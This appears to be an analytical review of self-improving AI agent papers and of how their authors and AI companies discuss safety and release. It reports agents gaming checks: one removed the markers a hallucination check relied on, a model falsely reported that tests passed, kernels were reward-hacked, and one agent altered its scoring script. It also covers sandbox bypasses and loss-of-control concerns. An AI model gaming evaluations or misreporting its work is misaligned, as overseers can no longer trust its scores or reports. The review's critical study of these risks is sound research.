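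| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In a simpler version of the system, the starting agent made all the changes, so no agent used its own improvements to make further ones. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full version, which leaves 11 points to attribute to self-improvement. Some of those 11 points may reflect extra spending, because a full run cost about $22,000 and a run of the simpler version about $10,000.

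Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that the agents became more skilled at changing themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

The scores may also overstate the agents' general skill. The program chose parents by their scores on the same tasks it used to measure progress, which favours agents that happen to suit those tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench, o1 could also see the private tests that determine whether a solution is correct, though the coding agents could not. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised answers.

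Zhang and colleagues also tested the final scaffolds with other models, as further evidence that the improvements are general. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%. But almost none of the improvement on Polyglot carried over to the same model, which scored 35.6% with the starting scaffold and 36.8% with the final one.

### What the authors wrote about safety

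The May 2025 preprint already had a substantial safety discussion. Zhang and colleagues warned that a system optimised only for a benchmark might introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour, that these faults could worsen over successive versions, and that the code might become too complex for people to understand.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes several precautions. The agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and could change only their own Python code, to improve their scores on coding benchmarks. The team monitored the scores and the code changes, and could use the archive to trace each change back through earlier versions. The paper reports "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior".

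In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues also list human oversight as a precaution. People monitored the run but did not approve each change. Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix that the system evaluates its changes without human intervention, so it could have built new agents from a faulty one before anyone looked at the faulty agent's code.

Zhang and colleagues also made the limited-scope argument, writing that sandboxing and the limits of current models kept the system within safe research boundaries. The argument was reasonable for an experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it depends on the model. Their own SWE-bench test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that putting a newer model into the finished scaffold can produce a more capable agent without another run of the loop.

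Zhang and colleagues set other limits on the system for practical reasons, not for safety. They kept the model's weights fixed because training is expensive and would have complicated the experiment. They kept the archive and the choice of parents fixed because they had a limited computing budget. They propose removing both limits in future work, so that an agent could rewrite the script that trains its model and edit the process that selects parents.

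### What the ICLR version added

The preprint's main text had no ethics statement. For ICLR, which recommends one, Zhang and colleagues added a statement on dual use, data licences, bias and conflicts of interest. They discouraged people from using the system without a sandbox or for security-sensitive work, and acknowledged that a rising benchmark score may not reflect qualities such as robustness. The preprint already included the sandboxes and time limits, so on these points ICLR's recommendation led them to explain the work more fully but did not make the experiment safer.

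In their paragraph on dual use, Zhang and colleagues judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits they name include auditable self-improvement and demonstrating practical safeguards.

The evidence for auditability is fairly good, because each change is readable code and the archive records which agent made it. The evidence for the safeguards is weaker. Running agents in a sandbox shows that sandboxing is practical, but not that it would contain an agent whose code tried to escape. Zelikman and colleagues had counted how often GPT-4 wrote code that would bypass the Self-Taught Optimizer's sandbox. Zhang and colleagues reported no similar count in their safety discussion, although they had an archive of agents to search.

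A larger difficulty is whether to count faster AI progress as a benefit or a risk. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that automating AI development, if done safely, would let people enjoy its benefits much sooner. For many critics, faster development is the main danger. The answer could change the overall judgement, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how much their work contributes to faster progress.

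In an appendix on safety, Zhang and colleagues write that they are confident their own work was never unsafe, "but scaled up versions of it could be". They also say there are good arguments both that such systems could do tremendous good and that they could do tremendous harm.

This does not strictly contradict the ethics statement, because someone could believe that a small experiment is worthwhile without knowing whether a larger one would be. But Zhang and colleagues also published the code and suggested ways to extend the system, so the effects of a larger version matter to the decision to publish. They don't say how much computing power, which models or what kind of access would make the system unsafe, so another team cannot tell whether its version is still within the range they considered safe.

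The conflict-of-interest statement is also narrow. Zhang and colleagues declare that no author has a financial interest in the products they evaluate. Three of the five authors list Sakana AI as an affiliation. The company builds automated research systems, so it could benefit from progress in self-improving agents even if the paper tests none of its products. Zhang and colleagues also state that employers and sponsors did not influence the experiments or the decision to publish.

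### The hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the same self-improvement loop could make AI systems safer or easier to interpret if the evaluation rewarded those properties, and they tried this on one fault.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without running the tool. For example, it would report that all tests had passed when it had run none. This is a serious fault in a coding agent because a user might rely on the false report.

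The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use. If the check found none, the agent could earn up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model, so the maximum average was 2. The scaffold recorded special markers when an agent used a real tool, and the scoring program checked whether those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text. If they did, the model had probably imitated a tool call.

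One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, without fixing the problem. It removed the markers that the check depended on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and compare it to reward hacking. The agent could not see the checking code while it was changing itself, so it may have found the loophole by accident while reorganising its records. An accident would not be much more reassuring, since the program scores accidental and deliberate cheating the same way. Here the cheating agent outscored the one that had made real progress. The researchers also found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the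 checking code.

The result does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' report of no harmful or malicious behaviour. No agent damaged anything outside the experiment, and nothing suggests that the agent intended to deceive. But disabling a safety check is an early form of the fault that a safety discussion should warn about. In the preprint's main text, they cited the experiment as an example of how self-improvement could help with safety, but they reported only in the appendix that the top-scoring agent had defeated the check.

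The experiment supports the safety-use argument only modestly. The agent that scored 1.67 shows that the loop can reduce a specific fault, but the experiment covered one fault in one model. Zhang and colleagues used only three tasks because they expected hallucination in one task to indicate hallucination in others. Later work on automated alignment research tests the argument more directly.

The main obstacle is measurement. Researchers could check for invented tool calls because they knew when an agent had used a tool. They have no equally simple way to score whether an agent is honest in general or whether its code is easy to interpret. With a poor measure, the loop might produce agents that only appear safer, and people would still have to read the code to find out. The researchers caught the cheating agent, which is good evidence for their claim that code changes are auditable, but reading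 every change would become much harder with thousands of agents.

### What came with the public code

In the ICLR version, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish all of the code and the full logs, including the history of changes in the archive, and to remove passwords for commercial models and other sensitive text from the logs. They referred readers to the safety discussion for concrete recommendations, though in the preprint that discussion mostly describes what the team did.

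The public *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository largely fulfils the promise of openness. It contains the code for both benchmarks, the prompts, the starting agent and the analysis scripts, and links to a folder of the models' output from the experiments. The setup instructions include Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, so users get the basis of a sandbox along with the code.

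The safety instructions are less detailed. On the repository's front page, the team warns that the system runs untrusted code written by a model. They say overtly malicious actions are highly unlikely with the current settings and models, but the code "may still behave destructively" because of limits in the model's capability or alignment. By using the repository, people "acknowledge and accept these risks".

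This warning states more plainly than the paper that the code could do damage. But it does not repeat the advice against security-sensitive or unsandboxed use, and it includes no instruction to monitor the changes agents make. It also gives no guidance on using stronger models, even though the reassurance applies only to the models the team used.

The AI Scientist, on which three of the same authors had worked, came with a licence that required users to disclose AI-written manuscripts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's front page has a warning with a request that users accept the risks, but it does not require any particular precaution. A licence term on sandboxing would have been hard to enforce, but users would at least have known what the authors considered the minimum. Code that runs only if it detects a sandbox would be a practical alternative. A determined user could remove the check, but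 it would protect people who skipped the setup instructions by mistake.

### What Hyperagents can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the step in which o1 decides what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this limit in *Hyperagents* (2026). Jenny Zhang was a lead author of both papers and did the later work during an internship at Meta.

The older design, the Darwin Gödel Machine, depends on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing its own code. Most other skills do not help in this way. "Hyperagents" gives the example that writing better poems would not help an agent edit its program.

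A hyperagent combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, such as grading a solution, while the meta agent changes the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The system still keeps an archive and selects parents much as before.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
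|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Evaluation | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then tried tasks outside coding, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, where accuracy rose from 0% to 71.0%. The zero is misleading because the starting agent did not give its answers in the required format. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to this task by hand, it reached 59.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

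### The transfer result

The most important experiment tested whether a hyperagent had learned something general about making improvements. The researchers first let hyperagents develop on two tasks, predicting paper acceptance and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

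To isolate the skill of improving other agents, the researchers froze the meta agent and let it create task agents for 50 rounds. They picked the best of these on one set of problems and measured it on another. The gain is

$$\text{imp@}50 = S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A_0)$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the test problems, $A_0$ is the task agent at the start and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the best one created.

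Hyperagents that had developed on the other two tasks had a median gain of 0.630 over five runs (95% confidence interval 0.540 to 0.630), compared with 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) for the initial hyperagent. Agents from the hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also gained almost nothing. A further test showed that the meta agents accounted for nearly all of the benefit, so the hyperagents were not simply reusing code for judging papers.

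The difference is statistically significant, but a large part of the 0.630 gain could come from fixing the answer format. All of the task agents started at zero because their answers were in the wrong format. The benchmark has four possible grades, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would be correct about 25% of the time. Even so, the initial meta agent usually failed to make this simple fix in 50 rounds, while the transferred ones made it and reached scores well above random guessing.

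The advantage also shrank when the researchers gave the initial hyperagent more time and let it keep rewriting its meta agent. After 200 rounds, it scored 0.610 on the mathematics task, compared with 0.640 for hyperagents with earlier experience, a difference that was not statistically significant. An existing human-designed grader scored 0.670. The experiment is good evidence that experience on one task can speed up improvement on another, but does not show that the experience leads to a higher final score.

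The researchers attribute the faster progress to tools that the hyperagents built for themselves, including a record of each version's scores and a memory file of what had worked, what had failed and what to try next. In one case, a hyperagent detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, and changes to correct this raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

These tools could make later systems easier to supervise, since a person can read the memory file to see why a change occurred. But the tools could also help agents improve faster than people can check them. The authors say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and they report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

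### Safeguards that may become "strained or infeasible"

Zhang and colleagues ran Hyperagents with precautions similar to those of 2025: sandboxes, time limits, restricted internet access, predefined tests and human oversight. But they are more worried in the safety discussion of *Hyperagents* about how long such measures will work. They warn that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that current safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable.

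"Hyperagents" describes a balance between what self-improving systems could contribute to human progress and how far people are willing to trust them. It does not repeat the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. This position is more cautious, but it gives developers no criterion for when to stop. The paper could have named a warning sign, such as agents producing changes faster than the team can review them.

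Despite this worry, they published the code, prompts, logs and the agents produced in the experiments, which lets others check the results and study the agents' faults. Roesner and Kohno's experiment with the poisoned benchmark shows that outside researchers can find problems in Hyperagents.

The transfer result also makes the release more useful to developers who want more capable agents, since anyone who downloads a meta agent that works well on new tasks can skip some of the rounds needed to develop one. Small teams with little money for experiments would probably benefit most. A more cautious release could have included the starting program and the logs but withheld the most transferable meta agents. Others could still have recreated them at some expense, and researchers who wanted to study them would have had to ask for access.

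### Whether the outer loop should stay fixed

Zhang and colleagues call the fixed parts of Hyperagents the outer loop. These parts include the evaluation, which measures how good an agent is, and the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* states that keeping them fixed improves stability and safety. The same paragraph describes letting hyperagents modify the evaluation and the parent-selection rule as a promising direction.

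They want this because a system cannot fully improve itself if people have permanently fixed how it searches and which tasks it must do well on. Progress in their experiments leveled off, and they suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be partly responsible.

But an editable evaluation is much riskier than an editable rule for choosing parents. An agent with a bad selection rule may waste time on weak parents, but the scores will show that progress has slowed. With an editable evaluation, as Pu and colleagues noted, a higher score may reflect only a changed measure, and people who rely on the scores might not notice. In a small example of this, an agent in the hallucination experiment got a perfect score by removing the markers, even though it could not edit the checking code.

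*Hyperagents* states that safety will increasingly depend on how accurate and robust the evaluation is. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had suggested building a part that the system cannot modify and that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Letting the system edit its evaluation would remove that protection unless developers kept a second, fixed evaluation that the system could not change.

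A fixed evaluation can protect only against the faults it measures. If it scores agents on whether their code works but not on whether the code is secure, an insecure agent can keep a high score for many rounds.

The researchers have tried letting hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, but not the evaluation. Starting from random selection, the hyperagents soon invented rules that favoured high scorers but still gave less-used agents a chance, much like the formula in EvoTest. The average test score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so Zhang and colleagues have not yet shown that developers would lose any performance by keeping the outer loop fixed.

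## Recent self-improvement papers with short statements or none

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers discuss safety at unusual length. Other teams working on self-improving agents have written a paragraph or two about risk, and one prominent team wrote no statement. The papers below are examples of how teams have handled the question. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each approach is.

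### AIDE²

In September 2026 Weco AI published Srikanth and colleagues' paper on AIDE², the system it had used to rewrite its research agent AIDE. In the system's inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score it can see, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. Each version's grade is its average score on a fixed set of tasks, with its solutions scored on data the agent never sees. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the previous best.

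During the eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the program accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the agent Weco's engineers had built over two years. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Higher scores are better, and the ranges show one standard error.

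| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

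The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent, but the comparison with the engineers' agent is less impressive than it sounds. The two nearly tied on FML-Bench, and on ALE-Bench the engineers' agent was a weak baseline because it did no better than the pared-down version that the loop started from. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each round edits the most recently accepted version. But the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the main run, so the improved agents never made the next improvement.

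To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps, and the average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to show a difference. They say a conclusive test would cost too much.

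### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task that was new to the loop. Each agent tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The agent could see how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in the training of a real model. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of its speedup in training.

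The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (21 of 38 combinations of kernel and model) to 32% for the final one (12 of 38), compared with 39% for the engineers' agent (15 of 38). The drop is encouraging, but the final agent and the engineers' agent differ by only three cases, which could easily be chance.

The figures have also changed since Weco first announced the result in July. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's summary of that announcement, gives 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the engineers' agent. Both sets of figures show a substantial fall, and if Weco used the same 38 combinations each time, only a few cases changed category.

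The measure of hacking is imprecise. A kernel can lose its speedup in a real model because the agent exploited the test or because it tuned the kernel for the wrong conditions. An agent that fails to speed up a kernel at all also counts as not having hacked. The fall in the hacking rate could therefore reflect better engineering as much as less exploitation of the test.

Hidden scoring is one plausible cause of the drop in reward hacking. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the program rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score but lost on the hidden one. A loop that used the visible score would have accepted many of them. The final agent also adds to its prompts a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which change reduced the reward hacking.

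### What Weco left out

The AIDE² paper contains no ethics, impact or safety statement in its main text or appendices. Weco did discuss risk in its July announcement, which Noqta quotes as saying that "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". This is a limited-scope argument, and the inconclusive ignition test gives it some support. But Noqta also quotes the announcement as saying that the system is the worst version of itself that anyone will ever see, which is a good reason not to rely on the first remark for long.

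A clear statement from the company might have helped readers, because others supplied their own interpretations. The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) began its account with "The Singularity just tested its own ignition switch".

An ethics statement would have plenty to discuss in this paper. The paper says that rising research spending yields less and less progress, and it presents self-improvement as a way to counter this trend. If this is right, AI capabilities could advance faster than they otherwise would, which the paper treats only as a benefit. It cites I. J. Good and later writers on whether AI could improve itself better than people can, but does not discuss what should happen if AI does so.

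The final agent also works with other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 to spend on each run, it scored 1858 using Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 using Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model. A better scaffold can therefore let people with a cheap model do some of what would otherwise require a leading one. This matters if developers rely on restricting access to their strongest models. The effect was smaller on MLE-bench, where the new scaffold gave Claude Fable 5 no clear improvement.

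Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that it is unclear which parts improve performance and which are useless leftovers. For example, when they checked the test runs, they found that a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky high score had never changed a choice. The average accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011, and the researchers describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some accepted changes may have contributed little.

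After only seven accepted changes, AIDE²'s developers could not say what some of the code was for. Weco treats this complexity as an obstacle to using the agents in its products, but it is also a safety problem. The Self-Taught Optimizer and Darwin Gödel Machine teams both cited readable code as a safety advantage of changing scaffolds instead of weights.

The most important omission concerns the evaluation. In one task, the hidden scoring script failed on every test case if any one case failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, and that seems accurate.

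But the patch also means the agent's code could affect how at least one task was scored, and the repair could raise the agent's own score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that a check relied on. A loop that selects by score would favour both the repair and the removal of the markers. Someone has to read the code to tell a repair from a trick, which is harder when there is a lot of leftover code. A safety section could have explained how the agent came to influence the scoring and whether Weco has since prevented it.

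The paper does not announce a code release. Weco uses a version of AIDE in its business, so it has a commercial reason to keep the code private, and Weco does not cite safety as a reason. The published description would help a competent team build something similar. For example, it explains that the final agent divides its attempts among five strategies and, at every fifth step, tries a different strategy on the best solution so far.

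### Gödel Agent

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with more freedom to change itself and includes a short ethics statement. The agent can read and replace its own code while it runs. At each step, a language model selects whether to inspect the code, test its performance, rewrite part of it or start another round of improvement. The agent can also rewrite the procedure that makes these selections. The researchers tell it in the prompt that it has the privileges it needs to improve itself, and give it tools for running code and calling other language models.

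In their ethics statement, Yin and colleagues warn that self-modification may lead to unpredictable behaviour, including errors and harmful results. They propose that changes take place in a sandbox and that clear rules limit what the agent may change "without stifling creativity". They also call for further research on the balance between safety and innovation.

These precautions are sensible, but the statement only proposes them. It does not specify whether the team used a sandbox in its own experiments or which changes the rules should forbid. The second proposal also conflicts with the project's purpose, which was to remove the limits human designers had placed on earlier agents. Yin and colleagues even suggest that future versions could fine-tune their own language models, which would widen the range of possible changes.

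The team could have made the warning more concrete by citing its own results. In 100 attempts to improve at a set of mathematics problems, the agent's performance dropped temporarily in 92 and ended lower than it started in 14. In four, the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself. The researchers present these figures as evidence of robustness, since most runs recovered. The figures are also a rare measure of how often an agent harms itself by editing its own code.

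Another experiment shows the kind of unexpected behaviour the statement warns about. When Yin and colleagues ran the agent without restrictions, it scored 90.6% on the mathematics test, compared with 64.2% for the version restricted to GPT-3.5. They found that most of the improvement across their tests came from the agent asking stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for help, which nobody had told it to do. This broke no rule, because the researchers had lifted the restriction, and they describe the result as a sign of the agent's potential. But an agent that consults a stronger model can exceed the abilities its developers expected, so a limited-scope argument based on the weakness of GPT-3.5 would have failed in this experiment.

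Yin and colleagues released the code to help other researchers. Their ethics statement does not discuss releasing the code, so there is no sign that the risks affected their decision to release it.

### EvoTest and the distant future

He et al. wrote a longer ethics statement for EvoTest, the agent that replays text adventure games. They first confirm that they have read and followed ICLR's Code of Ethics, then discuss bias, dual use and research integrity. They say the language models behind their agents may have absorbed prejudices from training data, but that the games are unlikely to bring these out.

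On dual use, the statement says that self-improving agents could have both good and harmful uses "in the distant future". It describes the work as early, foundational research in a controlled game environment, and says that understanding how agents learn there is a critical step towards safer and more reliable AI. The statement thus relies on both the work's limited scope and a claimed safety benefit.

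The games limit what could go wrong in the experiments, because an agent that makes a bad move in a text adventure only loses points. But little in the method is specific to games, and the same Evolver could help an agent that does office work or attacks computer networks. He and colleagues justify the research by saying that today's agents cannot learn during use, which severely limits their practical value. The aim of making agents more practical is hard to reconcile with putting dual use in the distant future.

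In the ethics statement, "sandboxed" refers to the game world. The Evolver can rewrite a Python function that summarises the player's progress. That function has to run on a real computer, and the researchers do not explain in the statement how they isolated it. The danger from such a small function is probably slight, but a reader could take "sandboxed" to mean that the researchers had contained all the code the system wrote.

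The main experiments measure game scores, so they give little support to the claimed safety benefit. He and colleagues did not test whether their agents became safer or whether the method helped people find faults. Their most relevant finding is that, without the rule that lets the program return to an older setup, performance sometimes fell sharply after a lucky score led the program to keep a poor one. The statement could have cited this evidence about stability, which is useful to anyone who wants a self-improving agent to be reliable.

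The treatment is brief even though the first author, Yufei He, was familiar with AI risk. Yufei He had also been first author of a 2025 paper on whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources as a means to some other end. EvoTest cites that paper, but only in a list of papers about agents.

He and colleagues published the full code and the main instructions they gave the Evolver. Their ethics statement, like Gödel Agent's, proposes no restrictions on release.

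### Checklist answers and the stock sentence

Authors can meet some conferences' requirements with even less text. Ye and colleagues, who found that two self-improving agents barely improved, answered "Yes" to the checklist question on broader impacts and pointed to their practical recommendations. This answer is partly reasonable, because their advice can stop people from trusting an agent whose improvement is not real, and a paper that shows a method's weaknesses gives little help to anyone who wants to misuse it. But advice on testing agents does not tell readers who could be harmed or how, and the "Yes" alone makes the discussion look fuller than it is.

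ICML asks for even less when a paper's implications are familiar. Authors can use its stock text, which describes their goal as advancing machine learning and doesn't highlight any particular consequence.

The stock text is accurate and saves time for a paper on a slightly faster optimisation method, but it fits self-improvement research poorly. A system that automates advances in machine learning changes how quickly the familiar consequences arrive, so "advancing the field" is what the statement needs to discuss. Researchers could still use the stock text for such a system, because they can truthfully say that they want to advance machine learning.

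Some papers on automated AI research include custom impact statements for ICML. PaperBench and PostTrainBench both mention acceleration in theirs, even though each paper only introduces a benchmark.

The stock text has one advantage over silence because it commits the authors to a claim. A reviewer can object that a particular consequence did need highlighting, and the authors would have to answer. Weco's paper contains no such claim to dispute. The advantage depends on a reviewer caring enough to object.

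### Venue, employer or capability

The table compares the AIDE², Gödel Agent and EvoTest papers with the short ICML statement on PostTrainBench. AIDE² has no statement, so its entries come from the paper itself.

| Paper | Venue | Harm named | Benefit named | Precaution | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues, AIDE² | Preprint from a company | No harm to society; code is hard to interpret | More efficient AI research, less reward hacking | Hidden scores and fixed budgets, to keep results sound | None stated; no code release announced |
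| Yin and colleagues, Gödel Agent | ACL, a language processing conference | Errors and harmful, unpredictable behaviour | More autonomous AI, innovation | Sandbox and limits on changes, both only proposed | None; code public |
| He and colleagues, EvoTest | Written to ICLR's Code of Ethics | Inherited bias, dual use in the distant future | A step towards safer, more reliable agents | Experiments confined to text games | None; code public |
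| Rank and colleagues, PostTrainBench | ICML | Help for people building more capable agents | Informed discussion of AI development | None in the statement | None; code public |

Venue best explains whether a paper has an ethics statement under its own heading. The Darwin Gödel Machine team added its formal statement only for ICLR, and a company that posts a preprint has no conference rule to follow.

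A paper's venue does not explain how much its authors say about risk. The first Darwin Gödel Machine preprint and the Hyperagents preprint both had substantial safety discussions, though no conference required one. EvoTest and the later Darwin Gödel Machine paper both followed ICLR's guidelines, but only the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes in detail what could go wrong.

The researchers' employer is a weaker explanation for a short statement. Weco sells research agents and might not want to advertise their dangers, but researchers at Sakana AI and OpenAI, which also build such systems, have written at length about the risks. Gödel Agent came entirely from universities and has a thin statement. The Self-Taught Optimizer and EvoTest both have links to Microsoft, but their authors differ greatly in how closely they examined possible harms.

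In March 2026, Bingchen Zhao and his co-authors warned in Hyperagents that safeguards for self-improving systems might become strained or infeasible. About six months later, he was second author of the AIDE² paper, which has no safety section. Zhao evidently knew about the concerns, but his co-authors, employer and intended readers had changed, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

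In these papers, a system's capability is the weakest explanation for how much its ethics statement says. Weco's statement is not the longest, even though AIDE² improves agents that do AI research and uses some of the strongest models in the group. The Self-Taught Optimizer was far weaker, but its paper included a much more careful discussion. Authors may respond more to how easily they can picture a harm than to how capable their system is.

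Who wrote a paper may matter more than any of these factors. Jeff Clune co-wrote The AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, all of which discuss risks in detail. The long statements are therefore not independent examples either, and a few people's habits could explain much of the apparent contrast between long and short statements.

### What a larger comparison would need

There are too few papers to tell these explanations apart. AIDE² differs from Gödel Agent in venue, employer, models and date, and any one of these differences could explain the missing statement. Papers outside this field also often lack statements. When NeurIPS made them optional in 2021, only about a third of papers appear to have included one.

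Readers can also learn little from a published paper about what happened before publication. Weco may have done a careful internal review without mentioning it in the paper, and another team may have written a good statement in an hour. Readers also cannot tell whether a team abandoned an experiment because of its risks.

A better study could begin with a list compiled for another purpose. Srikanth and colleagues, for example, cite about ten systems that revise their own code or methods of improvement. Researchers could collect every version of each paper, record the harms and precautions mentioned in each, and compare preprints with conference versions by the same team. That would isolate the effect of the venue fairly well. To learn about the employer's influence, they would need to interview more people who, like Zhao, have published similar work with different organisations, and ask what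 each organisation required.

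## How OpenAI and Anthropic report and release self-improvement work in 2026

Weco described its self-improving research agent in a paper. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models every day to help build the next ones, but much of that work never appears in a paper that could include an ethics statement. Instead, both companies published long posts in 2026 about how much of their research they have automated and why. They have to justify a whole research programme in these posts, which no conference reviews.

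### What the companies claim and admit

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, discusses the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor. Anthropic writes that this could do enormous good in science and healthcare, but might also increase the risk that people lose control of AI. It worries that the occasional misalignment of today's models (behaviour their developers did not intend) could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Even if people still directed the research, others could use systems this productive for mass surveillance or for propaganda tailored to each individual.

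On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and on defences against dangerous AI agents.

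OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. It says the benefits are reasons to develop useful automated research, but not necessarily to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much automation would turn the first into the second. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

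Anthropic relies more on a form of the replaceability argument. It argues that if one laboratory paused alone, little would change except which laboratory was in the lead. It thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

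This offer currently requires nothing of Anthropic, because the systems for verifying a pause don't exist. The company says it will help build them, and it admits that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It may also underestimate what pausing alone would achieve. If Anthropic's research is speeding up as much as its figures suggest, stopping it would remove part of the acceleration, at least until competitors caught up.

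A day earlier, OpenAI had taken a different position, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two companies' positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, states that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need to play a larger part. It lists automated research among the things that could amplify other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

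### Figures from the companies' own records

OpenAI and Anthropic did publish far more evidence than most ethics statements contain. Both compiled the figures below from their own records.

| Company and month | Figure | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May | Counts lines of code, whatever their value |
| Anthropic, June | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to Anthropic |
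| Anthropic, June | The best model made a small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 3 times in May 2025 | Depends on how slow the original program was |
| Anthropic, June | The best model proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases | Covers only cases where the researcher had taken a detour |
| Anthropic, September | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | A person still supervises |
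| OpenAI, September | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday | Measures running time, not results |
| OpenAI, September | Agents' success rates generally rose from January to July | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed human intervention |

The 64% figure needs particular care, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that people still do best. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose next step was better.

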